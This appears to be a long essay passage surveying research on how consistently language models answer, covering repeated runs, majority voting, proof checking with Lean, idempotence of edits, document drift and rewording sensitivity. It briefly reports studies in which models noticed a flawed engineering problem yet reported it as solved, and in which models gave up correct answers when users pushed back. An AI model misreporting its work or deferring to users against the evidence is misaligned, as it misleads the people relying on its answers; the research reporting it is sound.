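Variation between runs can also make a single test score misleading. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) reports how many of 30 flawed engineering problems models rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, so a single run could have given a score as low as 77% or as high as 97%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied less, rejecting 28, 29 and 28.

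### Models that repeat their mistakes

Many people would expect a better model to give more consistent answers, and often it does. Atil and colleagues' maths results show an exception. Their figures for ten runs at temperature zero divide the questions as follows:

| Result over ten runs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 34% | 44% |
| Same wrong answer every time | 55% | 6% |
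| Answer varied | 11% | 50% |
| Median accuracy of a run | 38% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer across repeated runs on 89% of the questions, but most of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o did so on only half the questions but was right far more often. Its lower agreement may be due to longer responses, since Atil and colleagues found across their tests that longer responses went with less agreement. Some of the apparent variation may also be extraction errors, because their program used hand-written rules to extract answers.

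In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran multiple-choice tests ten times with random sampling and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. Small models with two to eight billion parameters were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% at a temperature of 0.3, but its accuracy was 80.5%. It gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on 18% of the questions.

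In most of these tests, the settings cut off each output after three tokens, so the models had to choose a letter without any chain of thought. The agreement rate then depends almost entirely on the probability of one token. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 reduced the share of questions on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent from 79% to 50%, but raised the share of those consistent answers that were right from 73% to 86%. Agreement became a better sign of a correct answer because, at the higher temperature, only a letter far more probable than the others could produce nine matching answers. The model's average accuracy fell by only three points.

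A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a system called Luna Decisions answered 1,273 questions three times. Apart from two questions that failed in every run, it returned the same choice and the same probabilities for all four options each time. Its accuracy was 89.08%, so it gave the same wrong answer three times on 137 questions, and asking again would not have exposed those errors.

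The same thing happens with 2026 language models. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Each model answered 30 questions 12 times, three times for each of four versions of the request. The versions differed in which other statements the model could see and which answers it had to return. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 questions, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 25 questions, with one wrong answer among them. Its average accuracy was 87%, against 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

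Thirty questions are too few to rank the models. Some of the repeated "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, since a model that repeatedly gives the correct answer would be marked wrong if the key is incorrect.

Zhang and colleagues later tested four of the systems on 93 more contracts. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer 12 times, it was right 92% of the time. Jev, a cheaper system that picks from a fixed set of options, gave 12 matching answers more often, but was right only 80% of the time when it did. How reliable a unanimous answer is depends on the model, and users can only find out by testing the model on questions with known answers.

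### Legal questions with two defensible answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built the questions in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) from 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. A language model summarised each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and giving the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

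| Model | Cases where the verdict changed | Verdicts that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These models are old, and newer ones may vary less, but the study separates consistency from accuracy unusually well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most consistent, yet it agreed with the court about as often as GPT-4o did, and neither did much better than a coin toss. Judging by the figures, Claude named the losing party all 20 times in more than a third of the cases.

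Some of these verdicts are hard to call wrong, because an appeals judge had agreed with them. A legal expert read pairs of responses in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts and found no unsound analysis in any of them, so in these pairs a changed verdict didn't mean that one argument contained a mistake. The responses gave different weight to the same arguments. In one case, the verdict depended on whether the model thought a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, which is a vague legal standard.

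Most of the instability was specific to each model. If the models' answers had varied mainly because the cases were evenly balanced, they should have varied on the same cases. All three models varied on only 24 cases, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

### Majority voting

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of thought at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the best-known early result, in which sampling 40 chains per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a school maths test from 56.5% to 74.4%.

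Voting can pick the right answer even if most runs are wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven different wrong answers have 10% each. With enough runs, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. But if one wrong answer has 40%, it will win instead. Voting removes the sampler's randomness and leaves the most probable answer in the model's output distribution, which greedy decoding can miss.

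The guide is also wrong to claim that accuracy always rises with more samples. Adding votes makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. On a two-answer question, a vote among 101 runs is right about 98% of the time if single runs have a 60% success rate, but only about 2% of the time if they have a 40% success rate.

Voting can therefore lower the score on a whole test. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. A single run gets 60% right on average. Taking the majority answer from five runs gets 58%, and taking it from a very large number of runs gets 50%, because the majority answer is then wrong on every question in the weaker half.

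*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on hard science problems. On most of the problems, a vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. The overall score may not have fallen, though, because voting takes away at most 10 percentage points on a problem with a 10% success rate but can add 40 on a two-answer problem with a 60% success rate. The researchers also tried to predict which problems would benefit, using the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, but neither worked.

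Stronger models have less to gain from voting among repeated runs. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that if a model solves 98% of a maths test in one attempt, extra attempts can correct almost nothing. On Zhang and colleagues' contract questions, voting among three runs changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points, which is within random error. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was sent each of 30 questions 12 times in identical requests, it gave the same answer to a question every time, including five it got wrong, so voting could not have changed any result.

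Reasoning modes may make agreement between runs less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using almost 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This gives a wrong answer a better chance of winning a majority vote across runs.

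Akimitsu's exam seems to conflict with Althoubi's result. When a problem contained an irrelevant passage, models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, while models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. Akimitsu takes this to mean that the models without reasoning kept giving the same wrong answer, while the reasoning models' answers varied. However, only five of the 38 models had no reasoning mode, the changes were under two points on a 100-point scale, and the groups contained different models. Althoubi's comparison is better controlled because it changed only the reasoning setting. The two results may also be compatible, since Akimitsu measured how an irrelevant passage changed the consistency of all answers and Althoubi measured how often wrong answers matched.

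Althoubi also tested more elaborate voting methods, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none of the methods reliably beat a plain majority vote. Agreement is imperfect evidence of correctness, but it is hard to get better evidence from the samples alone.

### Selection by a checker

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program. With a reliable checker, a system needs only one correct attempt, so pass@k, otherwise a statistic about the model, becomes the success rate of the whole system. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time. A majority vote among the same attempts would usually be wrong, unless the wrong answers very rarely matched one another.

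The checker has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If only 1% of the model's answers are right, the checker will accept almost as many wrong answers as right ones. If 60% are right, less than 1% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

Good checkers are often unavailable. In Li and colleagues' tests, the checking program knew what the database should look like at the end, which a company handling a real request would not. The model's own report is a poor substitute, because many failed runs ended cleanly after changes that looked valid. A company also can't attempt a customer's refund 20 times and keep the best result unless it has a practice copy of its systems. For this kind of work, a company mostly can't take advantage of Kimi K3's 94% chance of at least one success, and a user would care more about average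 success and pass^k.

Mathematics is much better suited to selection, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used program for doing this.

### How a proof was found and why it is valid

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture is about polynomials, but its main consequence is that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third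 day.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because it had a certificate from Lean and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), published an explanation in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* the day after PSI's announcement.

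Neither reason depends on how the system found the proof. Language models normally run with random sampling, so a second run might have found another proof, taken a month or failed. The same text would be a valid proof whatever the temperature, the seed or the number of discarded attempts, because validity depends only on whether each step follows from earlier ones. Philosophers of science call this the distinction between discovery and justification, terms Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1938. A chemist may get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but other chemists accept it because of experiments.

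People who justify a result usually understand it too, but they don't have to. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a mathematician who had worked on the problem for years, compared reading it to reading something by a person on psychedelics. At that point, the only reason to accept the proof was that Lean had checked it.

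These proofs refute one argument, that a random process can't produce sound reasoning because its results are unreliable. A text can be completely reliable even if the process that produced it rarely succeeds, as long as a reliable method is used to select it.

Even one valid proof of an open problem is strong evidence that the system as a whole has considerable mathematical ability, because there was no proof to copy and chance isn't a plausible explanation. A proof of a solved problem could be copied from a book without doing any mathematics. PSI says that the proof builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians, but so do most human proofs. One success doesn't show what the system's pass^k is, or how often it fails on comparable problems.

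### Whether the model or the whole system reasons

The remaining question is whether that ability belongs to the model alone or to the model, sampler and checker together. Someone might argue that reasoning includes telling good steps from bad ones, and that a model that needs Lean to do this is only guessing. On this view, the reasoning belongs to the whole system, to which the model contributes suggestions.

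This argument is stronger when the system needs fewer attempts. A program that typed random characters could also find proofs if Lean checked its output, but with 30 characters to choose from, it would need about 10^1477 attempts to find a particular 1,000-character proof. If a model needs 1,000 attempts, Lean selects one candidate out of 1,000, which provides about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Ten such answers can't contain the ideas of a long proof, and the sampler's random numbers carry no information about the problem, so nearly all of the ideas must have come from the model.

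The calculation assumes that the checker only accepts or rejects finished answers. Many systems may also send Lean's error messages back to the model, divide a problem into smaller ones, or keep partial results for later attempts. Each of these can supply information that the model would not have produced by itself, which makes it much harder to tell which part of the system did the reasoning.

Published accounts of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof credit different contributors. PSI writes that its research system found the proof. Blanc and colleagues credit David Turturean, who led the work with Jim Halverson, using PSI's system together with the Anthropic model. Aaronson congratulates both researchers, the company and Claude, and says he doesn't know how much the system contributed compared with the model. Researchers could help settle this by giving the same model the problem many times without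 PSI's system, running the system with a weaker model, and comparing how often each succeeds.

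## What happens when a model is given its own output

Repeated runs of one prompt test determinism, while idempotence concerns what happens when a model gets its own output back with the same instruction.

Four simple operations on text show that determinism and idempotence are independent:

| Operation | Deterministic | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| Put every letter in lower case | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse the order of the words | Yes | No |
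| Replace a word with a random approved spelling, unless its spelling is already approved | No | Yes |
| Shuffle the words at random | No | No |

Reversing the word order of "dogs chase cats" always gives "cats chase dogs", but reversing the result brings back the original. Suppose a style guide approves both "adviser" and "advisor", and a spelling program replaces "advizer" with one of them at random. Two runs on "advizer" may give different results, but running the program again on either result changes nothing.

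A language model that samples randomly can be idempotent in practice if it almost always returns a finished text unchanged. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee idempotence, because the model can still change its own output when given it as input, just as word reversal does.

### When a second pass should change nothing

Idempotence is a reasonable requirement when a task has an end point. For example, correcting the grammar of a text that has no grammatical errors should leave it unchanged. The same is true of putting dates into a standard format, or checking a finished proof and repairing any gaps.

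If a second grammar pass changes something, either the first pass missed an error or the second altered something that was already correct. A model that fixed 90% of the errors on each pass and touched nothing else would reduce 100 errors to ten, and then to one. Each pass would bring the text closer to finished, even though the model wouldn't be idempotent, whereas a model that kept swapping one acceptable wording for another would never finish.

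Other tasks require a change every time. A model that continues a story should add something new on each pass, and one that halves the length of a text should halve it again.

Some researchers train models, mostly image generators, to be idempotent. *RIVET* (2026) applies the idea to voice editing and reports that it can make a model more stable when its training labels are unreliable. Idempotence isn't a sufficient goal on its own, because a program that always returns its input unchanged is also idempotent.

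### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o and several open-weight models. In each round, the model generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers used the most probable one as the input for the next round.

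The wording tended to settle into a two-step cycle rather than drift further away each time. In a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The repetition was approximate, since another phrase in the sentence changed slightly between rounds 7 and 9.

To measure the cycles, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one from two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. The cycles survived most attempts to break them:

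- Choosing at random between four prompts, or rotating between four models, left the two-step pattern in place.
- Raising the temperature made the texts differ more, but the pattern remained until the output became nonsense.
- A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. A text and its direct paraphrase would score only about 0.32.
- When the model also saw the previous paraphrase and had to differ from both texts, the cycle grew to three steps.

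The three-step result suggests that the model returns to an earlier version because it has been told not to repeat the text it was just given, and the version before that is a probable wording that meets this requirement. Passing on the most probable of ten candidates also encourages cycles, which weakened when the researchers picked a candidate at random. A two-step cycle in paraphrasing is therefore a minor defect at most.

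Wang and colleagues report that polished texts also alternated between two versions. The score for polishing was 0.86, although a text that had stopped changing would also score highly. The alternation is harder to excuse in polishing, because a polished text shouldn't need much more polishing.

### Greedy decoding and fixed points

A text that an operation returns unchanged is called a fixed point. If a deterministic operation can produce only a limited number of texts, applying it repeatedly to its own output must eventually bring back an earlier text, and the sequence then repeats forever. The repeating cycle may be a single text, which is a fixed point, or several. The operation is idempotent only if every input reaches a fixed point on the first pass.

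Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, counted fixed points in a simple greedy process. A program gives a model two random tokens, adds the most probable next token, drops the oldest one and repeats. Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 starting pairs on each of 17 models. In eight models, between 33% and 100% of the starts reached a fixed point, where a single token repeats forever. The share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although the two models are similar in size and have the same training data.

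We can learn little from this about ordinary use, where a model reads the whole conversation and not just the last two tokens. When Vera Zúñiga let the models see 16 tokens, the share of starts that reached a fixed point fell to zero in four of the six models tested. Adding nine tokens of text in front could also change the result completely. Still, the census is a concrete case where always taking the top token often fails to produce a stable result.

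### Drift in rewriting and editing

Repeated rewriting can also change the meaning of a text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

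Lower temperatures reduced the losses. In a smaller test with French, the easiest of the six languages in the study, a model at almost zero temperature lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at temperature 1 it kept losing facts. So greedy decoding can help a text settle, but here the text settled only after losing a few facts. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything also reduced the losses.

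*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that chains of rewriting can also pull texts towards particular levels of positivity, difficulty and length. A bias too small to notice in one output can become obvious after many rewrites.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested newer models on real documents from 52 fields. They paired each edit with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. A perfect editor would return the original document after every pair. This tests whether one operation undoes another, which is different from idempotence.

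None of the 19 models managed this reliably. After 20 edits, documents from Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, those from Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1, and those from GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score had fallen below 60 after 100 edits and was still declining.

The damage came mostly from occasional large errors. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, so a user who checked only the first few edits could easily miss the problem.

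The researchers made the test harsh on purpose by having nobody check the document between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* points out that real systems can add such checks, and that strong models lost less than 1% on Python code. Newer models may also do better. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7.

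### Asking "Are you sure?"

People often ask a model "Are you sure?" after it answers, which gives the model its own answer back along with the question. This tests whether the model keeps its answer when challenged. It isn't a strict test of idempotence, because the question is new text and may be a good reason to check the answer.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers were correct:

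| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 replaced 72 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only six mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its answers when asked that question, but gave up most of its correct ones when the user said it was wrong. How stable a model appears can therefore depend on how the challenge is worded.

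*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of repeating challenges for nine turns at temperature zero. When the researchers kept writing "Think again", the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% on maths questions. When they just repeated the question, accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points, so the challenge caused most of the decline.

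They also worked out where accuracy would end up if the challenges never stopped. Let a be the chance that a challenge turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and b the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a correct one. Accuracy stops changing when equal numbers of answers move in each direction, which happens at

b / (a + b)

In Saadat and Nemzer's "Are you sure?" test, GPT-5.2 changed 72 of 133 correct answers to wrong ones and 6 of 67 wrong answers to correct ones. If those rates stayed the same each time the question was repeated, its long-run accuracy would be 14%. The same calculation gives 95% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are only illustrations, because the rates probably change as the conversation goes on.

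Models also change correct answers at temperature zero when they read an argument for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) first had each model write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new conversation, the model answered a question correctly and then read one of its own arguments, without being told its source. With reasoning switched off, models changed between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%, and 30.4% when told that it had written the argument.

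Greedy decoding can also hide the problem. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) note in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model gives in to a challenge on 20% of random draws, its most probable response is still to keep its answer, so a greedy test would show no changes. They instead drew 20 responses per question and found that naming a particular answer in the challenge made small models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt it.

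*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) is the best-controlled study of recent models. It compared each challenged conversation with an otherwise identical one in which the user only asked for the answer again. On 240 short moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than the repeat request did, but had no such effect on Claude Opus 5.

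A model can answer the same prompt very consistently and still change its answer when that answer comes back with an objection. On stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict in all 21 initial runs, the opposing opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 17.5 points.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a change was an improvement. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its replies. With most of the polite challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and those replies usually ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and an opposing opinion made it abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. Counting changes alone would not distinguish Sonnet 4.6, which was checking its work, from Haiku 4.5, which was mostly deferring to the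 user.

### Retrying a payment

In software, idempotence matters most when a model can act. Suppose an agent pays an £80 invoice, loses the connection before the confirmation arrives, and tries again.

As with other online payments, the retry is safe if it carries the same identifier as the first request, because the payment service has stored that identifier. The program around the model should create the identifier before the first attempt, perhaps from the invoice number, and reuse it for every retry. A well-designed service rejects a retry that has the same identifier but a different amount.

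The model may explain the payment in completely different words the second time, but this doesn't affect whether the money is taken twice. Making the model deterministic wouldn't prevent a double payment either, because two identical requests without an identifier can still both go through.

### What a changed second pass shows

Suppose a model adds a comma while correcting a paragraph's grammar, then removes it when given the corrected paragraph with the same instruction. Each edit implies that the other version was wrong, so the model's standard for when the work is finished is unstable.

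This can happen even with greedy decoding. The model could add the comma whenever it is missing and remove it whenever it is present. Each pass would be repeatable, but the text would keep alternating between the two versions.

If a model's editing standard is unstable, there is good reason not to let it decide when to stop editing. This instability is weaker evidence that the model can't reason, because human editors also reverse their own changes, especially on matters of taste. What the model changes matters more than whether it changes anything. A second pass that fixes a real mistake improves the work, while one that damages a correct proof or calculation shows that the model's judgement of that work is unreliable.

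## Whether reasoning requires the same answer every time

When people conclude from varying answers that a model doesn't reason, as Cicek and colleagues nearly do, they rely on an assumption about reasoning that they rarely state. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A reasoner with the same grounds draws the same conclusion.
2. A language model with random sampling sometimes draws different conclusions from the same prompt.
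3. So the model does not reason.

The second premise is true of most chatbots. The first is plausible as a standard for good reasoning, but a student who works out 7 × 13 as 91 on Monday and 81 on Tuesday is doing arithmetic on both days, though badly on Tuesday. If the first premise is only a standard, varying answers show that a model sometimes reasons badly. They would show that it doesn't reason at all only if the premise held for all reasoning, good or bad.

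Requiring the same answer every time is doubtful even as a standard when the available reasons don't settle the question. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one conclusion. In each of the appeals cases that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, the judges had the same record and law, but one dissented. Few people would conclude that either the dissenter or the majority hadn't reasoned.

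A more careful version of the argument is based on what causes the variation. The sampler's random number has nothing to do with the question, so it can't be a reason for any answer. If a different random number would have produced a different conclusion, the conclusion depended on the number and was not based on reasons. Someone who settles a maths question by tossing a coin hasn't reasoned about it, even if the answer is right.

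### Lookup tables and fixed seeds

Giving the same answer every time is not enough for reasoning. A printed table of products always gives the same result for 7 × 13, but the table doesn't multiply. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of limited length. It would be far too big to build, but Block argued that even if it existed, it would have no intelligence of its own.

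Some critics argue that language models don't reason because reasoning requires giving the same answer every time, and the models' answers vary. This argument treats repeatability as necessary for reasoning, not as sufficient. With a fixed random seed and arithmetic that doesn't depend on other users' requests, a model returns the same text for the same prompt every time, so the argument gives no reason to deny that this model reasons. But fixing the seed doesn't change the network's weights or the probabilities it computes. A critic who still thinks the model doesn't reason needs a different argument, and that argument would apply equally to the model with random sampling.

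This reply answers the simple argument but not the version about noise. Even with a fixed seed, the conclusion may depend on which seed the user chose, and a seed is no more a reason than a coin toss is. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so it avoids that objection too. But the rounding experiments showed that a tiny, irrelevant difference can still change its answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

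### How much the noise decides

An answer can depend on noise to different degrees, but the version about noise treats this dependence as all or nothing. Suppose three models answer "prime" or "not prime" when asked about 97, which is prime, and 91, which isn't. The sampler picks "prime" if its random number is below the model's probability for "prime".

| Model | Probability of "prime" for 97 | Probability of "prime" for 91 | Share of random numbers for which the question changes the answer |
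|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Model 2 calls 97 prime and 91 not prime if the random number is 0.6, but calls both prime if it is 0.2. For any given random number, Model 3 gives the same answer to both questions, so it is only tossing a coin. Model 1 also uses random numbers, but its answer nearly always depends on which question it got. Two runs of Model 1 on the same question differ about 2% of the time, compared with half the time for Model 3.

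So the argument from noise is sound for Model 3 but has only some force for Model 2 and almost none for Model 1. An even split can be reasonable, such as when someone asks the model to guess the result of a fair coin toss.

Noise can also affect a conclusion by changing which reasons the model considers. In Suzuki's glucose meter case, the model quoted different studies in the "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" runs, and each verdict fits the study quoted. If a human inspector happened to open the file at one study and never reached the other, chance would have decided which study the inspector read, but the verdict would still be based on that study. The right criticism would be that the inspector overlooked half the evidence. The same criticism applies to the model if the quoted passage influenced its verdict, which a single transcript can't establish.

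### Two conditions on the distribution

These examples suggest testing the model's probabilities instead of comparing single answers. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives a precise way to do this. It describes a language model as a function κ that takes a text x and returns a probability distribution, κ(· | x), over what comes next. It then uses two conditions to describe logical behaviour.

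Højer calls the first one transformation invariance. If t(x) is a rewritten version of x with the same logical content, the distribution should hardly change:

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no outcomes. The number ε is the largest change the tester will tolerate.

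The other condition, inferential invariance, requires a high probability for valid conclusions. If y follows from x by a rule of logic, then

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is again a small allowance. For example, from "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining", it follows that the match is off, so a model should give that conclusion a probability close to 1.

Both conditions are about the distribution, which sampling doesn't change. Suppose a model gives the valid conclusion a probability of 97% with one wording and 95% with another, and the rest goes to "The match is on". The distance is 0.02, so the model does well on both conditions, although two runs on the first wording would disagree about 6% of the time. For a second model with probabilities of 99% and 40%, the distance is 0.59. Greedy decoding would make this model perfectly repeatable, but it would always draw the valid conclusion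 from the first wording and never from the second.

Greedy decoding can turn a very small failure into a large one. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the distance is only 0.02, but always taking the most probable answer raises it to 1.

The conditions work best for questions with a short list of possible answers. A text can support several conclusions at once, but two different conclusions can't both have a probability above one half. Equivalent prompts may also lead to answers that differ only in wording, which would count as a change in the distribution. The conditions also have to be applied together, because a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly invariant under rewording.

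Højer's own conclusion is stricter than the conditions. Training rewards a model for predicting text and doesn't enforce logic, so Højer regards any invariance as a by-product of regularities in the training data. Højer would call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense, rather than reasoning. On this view, measuring invariance would show only how stable a model is, and even a model that passed both tests wouldn't count as reasoning.

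That last step is the weakest. It depends on where a model's logical habits come from, not on random sampling. Højer summarises the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, which doesn't specify how the thinker learned to do so. People also learn much of their logic from examples. Højer refers to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's principle that a rational decision-maker's choices shouldn't depend on the wording of the options, but their experiments became famous for showing that people violate this principle.

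### How much rewording changes answers

Comparing answers to two wordings isn't enough to test invariance, because random sampling would produce some disagreement even if the wording stayed the same. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore also sent the original prompt twice. Each prompt described a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. The reworded version replaced some statements with equivalents such as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the statements again. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts for each length.

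| Model | Same answer to the same prompt twice | Same answer to original and reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.8% | 98.4% |

(The GPT-5.4 tests used a slightly different set of reworded prompts.)

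For GPT-4.1, random sampling alone caused disagreement on 3.6% of pairs, and rewording raised this to 12.1%. Most of the effect came from changing the statements rather than shuffling them. Agreement was 92.6% when the researchers changed only the order, and 80.2% when they kept the order and reworded every statement.

The two rows for Qwen3.5-9B are the clearest evidence that repeatability and invariance are different. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks with other vocabulary made the model almost as repeatable as GPT-4.1, but it still changed its answer on more than a quarter of the reworded prompts. Testing it only by repeating prompts would greatly overstate how much more reliable it had become.

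Part of the gap may come from extra uncertainty rather than a preference for a different answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" 95% of the time to one wording and 85% of the time to another. It would give matching answers on 90.5% of repeats of the first wording but only 81.5% of reworded pairs, even though "yes" is much more likely for both. The rewording would still have lowered the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points for no good reason.

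Reasoning before answering nearly removed the problem. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers on 99.4% of the reworded pairs in lines of up to 1,024 people. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, it was right on 94% of the original prompts and only 65% of the reworded ones. That test also changed the pattern of rewording, so length may not be the only cause. The failure also doesn't show a limit on long chains of inference, because the person at the front appears in just one statement, and that statement is enough to answer the question.

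A higher agreement rate isn't always an improvement. When Jiang and Zhai disabled a few components of another small model, its agreement across wordings rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy fell. The change had made its answers depend less on the question.

Models are also sensitive to how mathematical statements are worded. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether theorems were true, then asked again in equivalent words, for example with "√x ≥ 0" rewritten as "0 ≤ √x". Among 43 theorems that every model got right in the standard wording, DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41.9%. The runs used greedy decoding (temperature zero), so random sampling can't explain the changes.

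Some of these apparent failures may be mistakes in the test. Thomas and Thomas generated the rewordings with GPT-4o. They audited 15 of the rewordings that changed words like "if and only if" and found that 7 were not equivalent to the original. They also found four faulty rewordings in a published maths test, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. Anyone who uses rewordings to judge reasoning needs to check first that they keep the original logic.

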